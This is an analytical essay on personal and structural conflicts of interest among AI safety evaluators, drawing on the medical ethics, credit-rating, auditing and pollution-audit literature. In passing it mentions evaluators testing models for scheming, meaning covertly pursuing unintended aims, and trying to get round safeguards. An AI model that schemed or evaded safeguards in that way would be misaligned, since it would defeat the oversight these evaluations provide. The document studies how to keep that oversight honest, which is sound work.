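# Structural and Case-Level Conflicts of Interest in AI Safety Evaluation Organisations

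## Personal conflicts of interest and structural dependence

AI safety evaluators are outside organisations that test the advanced models of AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, or review the developers' safety claims. They look for unintended behaviour and for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. They also try to get round the safeguards on a model. The work ranges from automated question sets that take a few days to expert probing that can take several weeks.

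Four organisations come up most often. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its makers did not want it to have. Apollo reports in *About Apollo* that it tested OpenAI's o1 model before release in 2024 and ran evaluations for all the major developers in 2025. The other two organisations are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, began building its testing team in November 2023. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

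*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders should test AI models as well as the developers. It says that a developer's staff cannot foresee every way a system might do harm, and that close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts. It adds that the company deciding whether a model is too risky to release is also racing to release it, and that its safety staff may come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. It also cites joint work by the British and American institutes that found safety problems, which developers then fixed before release.

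The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* also claims that outside evaluations often have legitimacy because the evaluators are independent and have no conflicts of interest. Whether that is true of a particular evaluator depends a good deal on what counts as a conflict.

### Conflict of interest as a risk

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. Dennis Thompson's *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, defines it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to have undue influence on professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research (as quoted in Spevick, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, 2003).

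The primary interest is the purpose of the work, which for an evaluator is an accurate account of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2009) lists secondary interests besides money, including professional advancement, recognition, and favours to friends, family, students and colleagues. Most of these are respectable and become a problem only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to count and compare, and therefore to regulate fairly. Thompson did not consider it more corrupting than the other interests. An evaluator's wish to stay on good terms with a developer is therefore a secondary interest, although a rule about shareholdings would not cover it.

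On this account, a conflict of interest is a set of circumstances that exists whether or not it influences anyone's judgment. Identifying a conflict therefore does not accuse anyone of bias, so "I would never let that influence me" does not rebut it. If an interest such as shares does influence someone's judgment, the matter has become something else, perhaps misconduct or dishonesty.

Thompson argued that properly investigating a person's actual motives would be badly intrusive, and that outsiders could seldom reach a confident answer anyway, because many considerations go into a professional decision and people do not always know their own motives. Judging people by their results instead of their finances is often impractical too, because most people who rely on professional work cannot check it, and those who can may manage it only after the damage is done. Results are even harder to check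 in AI evaluation, where outsiders can rarely repeat a test on an unreleased model.

*Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter by a US National Academies expert committee, sets out six questions for judging how severe a conflict is. Three concern the likelihood of undue influence: how much the secondary interest is worth, how long and close the relationship is, and how much discretion the person has. The other three concern the possible harm: how important the primary interest is, how widely the consequences spread, and how accountable the person is for the decision.

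AI evaluators have wide discretion because their field has few standard methods. The British institute's staff described the science as too young for evaluations to certify that a system is safe. The consequences of an evaluation could reach anyone who uses the model or is harmed by someone else's use of it. This does not mean that evaluators are biased, but a tie that would be trivial for a laboratory technician following a fixed protocol could matter for someone deciding which dangerous abilities to test for, how hard to push the model and how to word the conclusion.

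### Four tools for individual cases

Most conflict rules for individuals rely on some mix of disclosure, recusal, divestment and waiting periods.

Disclosure means telling people about the tie. Thompson's standard is to disclose whatever those affected should want to know to judge how severe the conflict is. A statement that the lead author has a financial interest falls well short of this, while one that also gives the size of the holding and the author's part in the decision comes closer. He thought disclosure was often necessary but usually insufficient. Readers may not know how to interpret it, or may have no alternative if they dislike what they learn, and patients sometimes become more trusting after a disclosure when they should be warier.

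Recusal removes the person with the conflict from the decision, but it can be partial. In Thompson's example, a researcher who holds the patent on a drug may not run its clinical trial but may advise on the dose. An evaluator could similarly have a former employee of the developer explain how the company's systems fit together but take no part in writing the verdict.

Divestment removes the interest and leaves the person in place. A tester sells the shares or puts them in a blind trust, where someone else manages them without telling the owner what they are. It is the cleanest of the four options, but it works only for things that a person can sell or hand over, so it can't resolve a conflict that comes from a friendship.

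Waiting periods, also called cooling-off periods, put time between two roles that could conflict. An evaluator might bar new staff from reviewing their old employer for a year, since they may still be loyal to it. It might also bar departing staff from joining a developer whose model they have just assessed, which reduces the temptation to go easy on a future employer. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods in both directions.

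These tools need supervision. Without it, as Thompson warned, managing a conflict turns into simply permitting it. Recusal also needs an unconflicted colleague who can take over, and a large university usually has one. The situation is different when the conflict belongs to the organisation.

### When the conflict belongs to the institution

The Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) also defines an institutional conflict of interest as one that arises when an institution's own financial interests, or those of its senior officials, pose a risk of undue influence on decisions about the institution's primary interests. For example, a university has an institutional conflict if it owns part of a biotechnology company while its researchers test the company's product.

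Institutional conflicts are harder to police than personal ones. A dean who gains nothing from a professor's consulting fees can review them. When the university itself stands to gain, the standing of the dean, and of everyone else who could object, may depend partly on the university's finances. The committee concluded that a fully independent internal process is impossible because no decision maker inside the institution is fully free of the conflict. Its second-best answer was a standing committee of the governing board, with no conflicted members and at least one person from outside.

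The committee also noticed that institutional gains often serve the mission. Money from a company pays for research and teaching, and no individual keeps it, so an official who protects the relationship can sincerely believe that this is responsible. The public tends to agree, at least at first. The argument for the tie is plausible and often correct, which keeps people from examining the tie.

In one of the committee's examples, the American Academy of Family Physicians expected about $34 million, or 42 percent, of its $80 million budget for 2006–07 to come from the pharmaceutical industry, mostly through advertising in its journal and exhibits at its meetings. Its staff calculated that refusing all industry money would raise each member's annual dues by about $600, to roughly $1,000. New officers would have faced the same increase. The Society for General Internal Medicine adopted limits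 that apply whoever runs the organisation, capping outside sources at 33 percent of its operating budget, for-profit health companies together at 10 percent and any one of them at 5 percent.

The Institute of Medicine's category does not quite match structural dependence, which is an organisation's reliance on those it judges, regardless of which individuals do the work. The category is too broad because it includes a dean's private shareholding, which the dean could sell. It is also too narrow because it covers only financial interests, and an evaluator can depend on a developer for things other than money.

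Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, used the term "institutional corruption" in *Institutional Corruption Defined* (2013) for a systemic and strategic influence that is legal, perhaps even ethical by current standards, but diverts an institution from its purpose or weakens its ability to achieve it. Systemic means regular and predictable, and strategic means that others use the influence to bring about the deviation. Lessig compared it to a magnet that pulls a compass needle away from north although nothing is wrong with the compass. Decent people with good intentions can work in such an institution and still defeat its purpose. Lessig also stressed that calling an influence institutional corruption is not an overall verdict on it, because its benefits may outweigh its harms.

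Institutional corruption in this sense is a stronger charge than structural dependence and needs more evidence, because Lessig's definition requires an actual effect, whereas Thompson's conflict of interest is only a risk. An evaluator could rely heavily on a developer and still publish everything it finds. Lessig's condition that the influence be "strategic" raises a further difficulty. An evaluator's staff might soften a report because they guess it would annoy the developer, even if the developer has never hinted at this. The developer's influence would then have weakened the report without anyone using it for that purpose.

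Thompson (2018), in *Theories of Institutional Corruption*, argued that an institution usually accepts troublesome support because it needs it. A government can simply ban bribes, which serve no proper function, but a reformer who wants to remove campaign contributions has to find another way to pay for campaigns. He made the same point about drug research, which needs funding but need not get it directly from drug companies, and about auditing firms, which should not depend entirely on fees from the company they audit.

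### Staff, money, access and research agenda

Evaluators can come to rely on developers through four channels, and the prospects for finding another source differ a good deal between them.

Staff movement between AI developers and evaluators, known as the revolving door, can create conflicts of interest in both directions. Evaluators want to hire people who have built or tested advanced models at a developer, because those people know where to look for problems. These hires may still own shares in their former employer, have friends there and share its ways of thinking. Developers also want to hire skilled evaluators, and an evaluator who expects to apply for a job at a developer has a reason to avoid displeasing it now.

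Most conflict-of-interest rules focus on money. A developer may pay an evaluator a fee, make a donation, or give in-kind support (free model use, computing or staff time). METR, for instance, takes no funding from AI companies but uses a significant amount of free model access from them. An outside donor or a government can in principle pay to replace any of this support.

Access is harder to replace because only the developer has its unreleased model, internal monitoring records and staff. An outsider's access is discretionary when the developer may refuse, narrow or withdraw it. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant such access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. METR's staff said early on, in *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, that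 this role would depend partly on whether companies were keen to work with them and would give the necessary access. The need for access is also growing. In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that meaningful outside testing requires embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access equivalent to an employee's, because tests on a finished model come too late to catch some incidents.

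The research agenda is the least visible of the four. Evaluators and developers run studies together, adopt each other's methods and, often without meaning to, decide together which dangers are worth measuring. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on training models not to scheme. METR helped develop the idea that developers should tie their safeguards to measured capabilities, and many developers have since written policies based on it. Both projects may well have made AI safer, but an evaluator that helped design a safety approach is not in the best position to judge whether it was right, and checking individual reports will not reveal the problem. Thompson made a parallel point about medicine in 2009, arguing that peer review is better at testing the results of a particular project than at questioning the direction of a whole field.

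Not all of these ties should be treated as corrupting. Thompson accepted that serving the primary interest may sometimes require tolerating a conflict, as when the discoverer of a treatment is the only person who knows enough to help design a valid trial. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar problem in AI, where outside assessors may be free of conflicts but often lack the access they need to assess risk. An evaluator with no ties to developers would be independent but might have little to say about risk.

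### The replacement test

A conflict of interest is personal if the pressure to go easy on the developer would disappear once equally able people with no ties to the developer replaced everyone at the evaluator. The new staff would have no shares in the developer, no old colleagues there and no plans to work there, but the evaluator's contracts, budget and schedule would stay the same. If the new staff would feel the same pressure, the conflict is structural.

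A hypothetical tester owns $100,000 of shares in a developer and is scoring its new model for hacking ability. A bad score could delay the release and lower the share price, so the tester has a financial interest in a mild one. This conflict is personal because replacing the tester with someone who owns no shares would remove it. Ordinary remedies are therefore suitable, and the tester can sell the shares or move to another company's model. Disclosure alone would be weaker because the tester would still own the shares, though readers could at least take that into account.

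An evaluator can depend on a developer even if none of its staff own shares in the developer or have ever worked there. Suppose the team is finishing a report on one model, and its next project, which pays six salaries, needs access to the developer's following model. The developer can refuse access without giving a reason. The team must decide whether to keep an unflattering finding that is probably right but rests on few test runs. Replacing the whole team, including the director, would not remove the conflict, because the new staff would need the developer's consent to fund the same six salaries.

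Case-level tools do almost nothing about structural dependence. Divestment does not apply because there is no financial stake to sell. Recusal would pass the decision to a colleague under the same financial pressure, and a waiting period does not apply because nobody is changing employers. Disclosure would make readers aware of the pressure without relieving it. A change in the arrangement would relieve it, such as a binding promise of access to the next model, made before the developer sees the findings on the current one.

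In early 2026 METR examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR's work still relies on good relations with companies. This affected the design of the exercise, which let a company drop out silently, and smaller judgment calls, such as how readily METR contested a company's redactions. METR does not suggest in this account that anyone's personal finances played a part. It stands by its conclusions, and nothing in the account shows that they were wrong.

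Some philosophers would dispute the idea that a pressure can belong to an arrangement. In Thompson's 2018 account of the debate, Seumas Miller holds that institutional corruption typically requires individuals who knew, or should have known, what they were doing, or who could have avoided contributing to it. Maria Paola Ferretti goes further and always traces it to somebody's culpable conduct. They have a point about responsibility, since the director in the invented case could publish the finding and accept losing the next project. Thompson himself thinks individuals can still be responsible for trying to change a bad arrangement. But an arrangement that produces candid reports only when the director is brave will not produce them every time, and the replacement test is a way to find such arrangements, regardless of who is to blame. The test identifies the source of a pressure but does not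 measure its strength, and a large shareholding may well distort a report more than a mild worry about next year's access.

Real cases often mix personal and institutional conflicts, and Thompson's later framework allows for hybrids that are more or less institutional. Staffing is the clearest example. If one member of a twelve-person team used to work for the developer under review, the conflict is personal, and that member can step aside while the other eleven continue. If nine of the twelve came from developers, recusing them would leave three people, who might lack the skills to finish the evaluation.

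The replacement test needs care here, because replacing all twelve with people who have no ties to developers would remove the problem only until the next round of hiring. If most people learn this work at developers, the evaluator's next recruits will come from them too, and the twelve replacements will soon notice that developers are also the obvious place to go next. The evaluator still needs to handle each former developer employee as an individual case, for example through recusal or a sale of shares, but the recruitment pattern will continue unless people can learn the work and make a career in it elsewhere.

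## Why honest evaluators can still give biased results: the theory

Dependence on developers can distort what the public learns about a model even if every evaluator reports exactly what they believe. Most of the theory comes from research on credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a bond or other debt is to go unpaid, and auditors, who check company accounts. In both trades, the company under review usually chooses and pays its reviewer, an arrangement known in the ratings business as issuer-pays. Bias can enter in several ways, and recusal and disclosure do little about most of them.

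### Publishing only the best result

Suppose a developer asks three outside evaluators to estimate what share of harmful requests its model refuses. The true figure is 80 percent. All three evaluators are competent and unbiased, so each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. Their errors are independent and normally distributed (the bell curve), with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The developer sees all three estimates and publishes only the highest.

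All three estimates will fall below the truth only one time in eight, so the published figure will be too high seven times in eight. The largest of three independent draws from a standard normal distribution has an expected value of 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, so the published figure is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations, which here is 4.2 points. The average error would be 0.56 standard deviations with two evaluators and 1.54 with ten, so hiring more evaluators increases the bias. If the developer published all three estimates, readers could average them and get an unbiased figure with less random error than any single estimate.

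Requiring the developer to publish every result it commissions would help here. Recusal and financial disclosure would change nothing, because the evaluators have no conflicts of interest and no financial ties to declare.

The bias grows in proportion to the evaluators' random error. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) examines this problem, assuming that rating agencies truthfully report what they find. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) summarises the earlier paper's result that noisier information gives companies more opportunity to shop for ratings and take advantage of naive investors. AI evaluation has so few standard methods that two good teams can reach quite different estimates.

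Bolton and colleagues modelled a market with two kinds of investor. Sophisticated investors understand everyone's incentives, while trusting investors take ratings at face value. In this model, if there are enough trusting investors, a market with two truthful agencies is less efficient than a market with one. The second agency could add information, but it also gives the company selling the investment another chance to get a good rating, and the company doesn't buy the bad one. Requiring companies to buy both ratings would remove the problem.

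Selection causes less bias when evaluators make similar mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expected bias in the three-evaluator example falls from 0.85 to 0.60 standard deviations. If their errors are identical, the bias disappears, but averaging their results no longer reduces the error. Readers could also correct for selection if they knew how many evaluators had looked at the model, but often they won't know. Brian Clarkson, then president of the rating agency Moody's, acknowledged that investors could not tell which agencies had seen a deal without being hired to rate it.

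A developer with only one evaluator can still select which results become public by staying silent about those it dislikes. In Bolton and colleagues' model, sophisticated investors treat a missing rating as a signal, while trusting investors keep their prior view. A publication rule would not prevent a developer from informally sounding out several evaluators and commissioning only the one that seems most lenient. Bolton and colleagues raise the same worry about rating agencies and suggest that a regulator may need to audit the process.

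### Needing the next contract

Unlike selection, the hope of future business can change an evaluator's findings. In Bolton and colleagues' model, a rating agency receives a private signal about an investment and proposes a rating. The company pays only if it wants the rating published, and no company pays for a bad one. An agency with a bad signal can therefore tell the truth and earn nothing, or give a good rating and collect the fee. If it gives the good rating and the investment defaults, investors find out that it lied and ignore its ratings from then on.

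The agency inflates the rating when its fee, F, is greater than qR, where q is the chance that an investment with a bad signal will default and R is the value of the agency's future business. If that business is worth $10 million and the chance of default is 30 percent, the agency inflates the rating for any fee above $3 million.

The agency in this model lies knowingly, so it is not an honest evaluator. But an honest evaluator can face the same incentive, which may influence choices that involve no lying, such as how many days to spend trying to break a safeguard.

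An AI evaluator often stands to lose access to the next model. Suppose access is worth V in every period from the next one onwards, and the evaluator values a benefit one period away at a fraction d of the same benefit today. All future access is then worth Vd + Vd² + Vd³ + …, which adds up to Vd/(1 − d). If a harsh report adds a chance p of losing access for good, the expected loss from that report is pVd/(1 − d). With the invented values V = 1, d = 0.9 and p = 0.2, future access is worth 9 and the expected loss is 1.8, or nearly two periods' worth of access.

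With the same numbers, a whole field could become biased without any evaluator changing a judgment. Imagine 100 honest evaluators with strict standards and 100 equally honest ones with more lenient standards. Each period they test a model that only the strict group judges harshly. If each harsh judgment carries a 20% chance of losing access, about 33 of the strict evaluators would still have access after five periods (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), compared with all 100 of the lenient ones. About three-quarters of the remaining evaluators would then be lenient.

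Recusing an individual doesn't change V, d or p. Disclosure might do more, depending on who reads it. In Bolton and colleagues' model, sophisticated investors already know about the conflict, and the agency inflates its ratings to influence trusting ones. Disclosure therefore helps to the extent that it makes trusting investors sophisticated. Some have little reason to become so. Bolton and colleagues give the example of a pension fund manager whose pay barely depends on how the investments perform. A business that needs an outside safety report only to satisfy its own lawyers might likewise have little reason to scrutinise an AI evaluation.

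Changing the terms of payment works better in the model. If the company pays before it knows the rating, and pays the same amount whatever the rating is, the agency has no reason to inflate it. Companies could still shop around, so Bolton and colleagues combine upfront payment with compulsory publication of every rating. They also want someone to oversee the agencies' methods, because an agency that has already been paid may not do careful work. They concede that repeated dealings could bring back the incentive to inflate ratings. An AI evaluator's need for access to the next AI model might have the same effect.

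### Reputation as a restraint

Rating agencies have long argued that they would not risk being lax, because their business depends on their reputation. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) tests this argument in a formal model and finds that it holds only when a large enough share of an agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Once complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and when its reputation is good enough, it inflates ratings every time. An agency may build trust through accurate work and then use it to sell inflated ratings. A good record is therefore weaker evidence about an evaluator's next report than it seems, at least if the evaluator's incentives have changed since it earned that record.

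The incentive also depends on how important the individual client is. Bolton and colleagues found that a rating agency is more inclined to inflate ratings for a company that brings repeat business or large deals. In the access illustration, suppose the evaluator works with four developers that are equally valuable to it and decide separately. A harsh report on one of them puts only a quarter of the evaluator's access at risk, and the expected loss falls from 1.8 to 0.45. If the other three also withdrew whenever the first did, the expected loss would go back up to 1.8.

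Reputation also works only if somebody can discover the bad rating. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can tell for certain, after a default, whether the agency lied, and they call this assumption somewhat extreme. In a two-period version of their model, the agency always inflates ratings in the last period because it has no future business to protect. If the chance of exposure is q, the agency tells the truth in the first period only if future profits matter more than 1/q times as much as current ones. With a one-in-four chance, that means more than four times as much.

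A rating agency's mistakes are less likely to be exposed in good times, when fewer investments fail. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, likewise treat the value of reputation as varying with fee income, default rates, competition for analysts and expectations about the future. An AI evaluator's mistakes could be even harder to expose. A dangerous ability might go unused for years, and if someone did use it, outsiders might struggle to tell whether the evaluator had been lenient or unlucky.

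Cole and Cooley are less pessimistic. In the model they present in *Rating Agencies*, reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments, and they dispute the common view that issuer-pays ruined the value of ratings. Some distortion remains even in their model, because the buyer of a rating need not reveal it. The case for selection bias is therefore stronger than the case that repeat business corrupts the ratings themselves.

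An evaluator could even benefit from being harsh, because a tough report that proves accurate may improve its reputation and bring new donors, government work or more press attention. Suppose the report brings a lasting gain of g per period, starting in the next period. That gain is worth gd/(1 − d), which outweighs the expected loss of access whenever g is greater than pV. With the earlier numbers, g would have to exceed 0.2, or one-fifth of the value of access. Many evaluators might gain that much. A developer may itself prefer a tough evaluator, since praise from a lenient one does little to persuade others.

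This argument has limits. An evaluator that loses access may gain a reputation but have little left to test. The argument also depends on readers being able to recognise that the harsh finding was right. If they reward alarming reports regardless of accuracy, the evaluator acquires an opposing secondary interest in producing alarming findings.

### Moral seduction

In the economic models, agencies consciously weigh costs and benefits. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that deliberate corruption is probably the exception among auditors. It uses the term "moral seduction" for a gradual build-up of pressures that leads professionals to slant their conclusions without realising it. People with a stake in a conclusion tend to focus on the evidence for it and examine contrary evidence more critically, and they sincerely regard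 the result as fair. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports a later experiment in which participants seemed to believe their own biased assessments.

Moore and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented audit. In the first year, the auditor lets the client keep an accounting practice that is barely permissible. In the second year, the client goes slightly too far, and the auditor overlooks it, partly because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. By the third year, the accounts clearly break the rules, but the auditor approves them in the hope that the client will fix the problem before the next audit. In the fourth year, the auditor and client are covering up the problem together. An AI evaluator might similarly begin by accepting a developer's doubtful reason for leaving out one test. If the evaluator then insisted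 on that test for the next model, it would be admitting that it should have insisted the first time.

Auditors are especially exposed to bias because they approve or reject accounts written by others. Moore and colleagues cite research showing that people are more willing to endorse another person's biased proposal than to make one themselves. An evaluator that reviews a developer's safety report is in a similar position, while one that designs and runs its own tests is less exposed.

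The timing of the penalties also encourages bias. An auditor who objects disappoints the client immediately and may lose income, while one who goes along faces only a chance of disgrace later. People often risk a larger loss to avoid a certain one. Some economists have argued that big audit firms can resist pressure because no single client is vital to them, but Moore and colleagues reply that a partner's career may still depend on one account. Arthur Andersen, which audited the failed energy company Enron, had an internal professional standards group, but top management overruled its recommendations on Enron.

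Recusing a tester who owns shares would leave the rest of the team exposed to the same drift. Replacing whoever made last year's decision would help more, because a newcomer has no earlier mistake to defend. Moore and colleagues would replace the whole audit firm after a fixed term of perhaps five years, during which the client could not dismiss it. The audit committee of the client's board would choose the firm. Auditors would make their own assessments instead of ratifying the client's, and they could not sell the client other services or take jobs there. Opponents of rotation say that it is expensive and that new auditors don't know the company. Moore and colleagues think the risk is overstated but admit that the evidence on whether rotation improves audits is mixed.

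Disclosure is a weak remedy for drift, since evaluators can disclose a tie but not a bias they don't know they have. Moore and colleagues cite research suggesting that disclosing a conflict may even make professionals more willing to give biased advice. Recipients also find it hard to ignore advice, even when they know it is meant to manipulate them.

The theory is difficult to check in any one case. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission held hearings on auditor independence in 2000, its commissioners looked for an email or memo that would prove deliberate corruption. Moore and colleagues point out that no such message would exist if the bias were unconscious. That is a fair reply, but it means that the absence of such a message can't count against their theory. Their prediction that ethical lapses usually start with ambiguous decisions and gradually get worse is easier to test,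 because a run of sudden, blatant frauds would be evidence against it.

Drift also needs room for interpretation, so an evaluator that fixes its tests and pass marks before seeing any results has fewer chances to favour the developer. Having to justify their work to experts whom they respect, and whose opinions they can't easily guess, also helps evaluators because it encourages self-criticism. Having to justify it to a client whose wishes are well known discourages self-criticism. The same psychology can also bias evaluators against developers. An evaluator who took the job out of fear of AI, and whose colleagues and donors share that fear, could just as sincerely read too much danger into an ambiguous result.

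## Experiments on auditors and inspectors

Researchers have tested parts of this theory on students guessing the value of coins in a jar, on professional accountants, and on auditors and inspectors at work. In the laboratory, they have mostly tested whether disclosure or fixed pay makes people more objective. In the field, they have studied what happens when an auditor's or inspector's working arrangements change.

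### Disclosure and the coin jars

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) points out that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. However, *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can make advice worse. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in detail.

The participants were 147 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University. Some, the estimators, guessed how much money was in each of six jars of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. The others, the advisers, examined the jars up close, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote a suggested value for an estimator. One group of advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. Two other groups earned more when the guess was high,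 and in one of these the estimator could read this in a large, bold note on the advice form.

The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with no conflict, who earned more for accuracy, suggested an average of $16.48, those with an undisclosed conflict $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16. Every adviser also gave a private best estimate and could earn extra money if it was accurate, so Cain could measure how far each one exaggerated. On average, advisers with no conflict stayed within a dollar of their private estimates, those with an undisclosed conflict went $3.32 above theirs, and those with a disclosed conflict more than $7 above.

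Cain gives two possible reasons. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect a warned reader to discount their advice, and they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Readers could still come out ahead if they discounted the advice enough, but Cain and colleagues found that they generally don't. Another experiment in the dissertation suggests how hard it is to discount enough. In it, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a figure that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some were told that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Their answers still followed the figure, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

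These advisers earned more when a stranger guessed higher. AI evaluators rarely gain so directly from exaggerating, so they are probably less tempted to do it to offset a reader's scepticism. The second mechanism, which psychologists call moral licensing, seems more relevant. An evaluator's staff could feel that a frank paragraph about free computing from the developer has dealt with the conflict of interest, and then be less careful about the rest of the report. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) studied both mechanisms further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* and again found that disclosure can lead to more biased advice.

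*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews several other experiments in which disclosure helped. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when audiences received feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same when audiences could punish bad advice. Sah found that disclosure could remind advisers of a professional norm of putting clients first.

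Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, so feedback often exposed those whose advice fell outside it. In Church and Kuang's experiment, an adviser who had given bad advice was certain to pay a penalty if the investor asked for one. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but Church and Kuang acknowledged that punishment might work less well where bad advice could result from bad luck. Disclosure is therefore probably least useful for judgments that nobody can check later, such as whether a team tried hard enough to break a model's safeguards.

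### Fixed pay and loyalty to a client

In Bolton and colleagues' model, fixed fees remove the reason to inflate ratings, but experiments that Moore and colleagues published in 2010 suggest that people may still favour their client.

In one experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same material about a company for sale. After advising their own side, the agents gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see. A panel of accounting and finance professors had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned a $3 bonus if their valuation came within $3 million of that figure. Some agents received a fixed $9 for their work, some a payment that depended on the sale price, and some a small base payment with a chance of further business from their client.

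Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million, although both had a reason to be objective. The form of payment made no significant difference. The agents knew that their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'.

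The finding about payment is weak evidence, because the experiment had only 56 agents, or about nine for each combination of role and payment, and could easily have missed a moderate effect. The gap between the two sides is more convincing, and representing one side was apparently enough to produce it. In another experiment with 112 people, every agent received a fixed $9, and sellers' agents still valued the company at $16.5 million, compared with $11.3 million for buyers' agents. Some agents never met their client and others spent a few minutes getting to know them, but this made no significant difference either.

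Moore and colleagues also tested 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. The auditors judged five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half of them read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29 percent of the time and the second group 21 percent (p = 0.037).

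That effect is modest, and the difference between the two groups' own valuations was not statistically significant. But the client was hypothetical, and a real one might well have more influence. The auditors also had reasons to be on their guard, because the consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias, and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had just collapsed. They were no more biased when they assessed the company's figures before working out their own than when they did so afterwards. This does not support the idea that reviewing someone else's work is especially risky, although the test is limited because every auditor did both.

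### The Gujarat trial

The best field evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run there with the state's environmental regulator.

Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute had needed an annual environmental audit. The private auditors in the trial visited each plant three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. The system already had safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, a stricter limit than Moore and colleagues proposed for financial auditors. The regulator also recertified audit teams every two years and could ban those that filed false reports.

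These safeguards did not work well. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

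- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- They sent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew that these back-checks took place but not where or when.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

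Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at plants under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93 percent of these plants as within the legal limit, with 73 percent in a narrow band just below it (75 to 100 percent of the limit). The colleges found only 19 percent in that band and 59 percent over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

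The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 percent, or 23 percentage points. Some misreporting remained. Auditors still put 39 percent of particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

Nine of the audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come from more honest firms joining the trial. This comparison is close to the replacement test in reverse, because the arrangement changed while the firms stayed the same, although a firm could have sent different employees to different plants.

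About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. This difference is partly due to a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

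Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator was most likely to act on accurate reports about them. When inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities over 70 percent of the time. It did so less than 10 percent of the time when pollution was under one and a half times the limit.

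### Which part of the reform worked?

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part of the package separately, so each plant got either the whole package or none of it. The 80 percent reduction is therefore the effect of the whole package, and the trial doesn't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone.

Auditors under the new system reported higher pollution from the start, before the accuracy bonuses existed, so the bonuses can't explain the whole difference. Reported pollution then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, which suggests that they helped too. This second comparison is less reliable because it relies on timing instead of random assignment. Tentative evidence suggests that back-checks also helped. At plants under the old system, audit firms reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a back-check.

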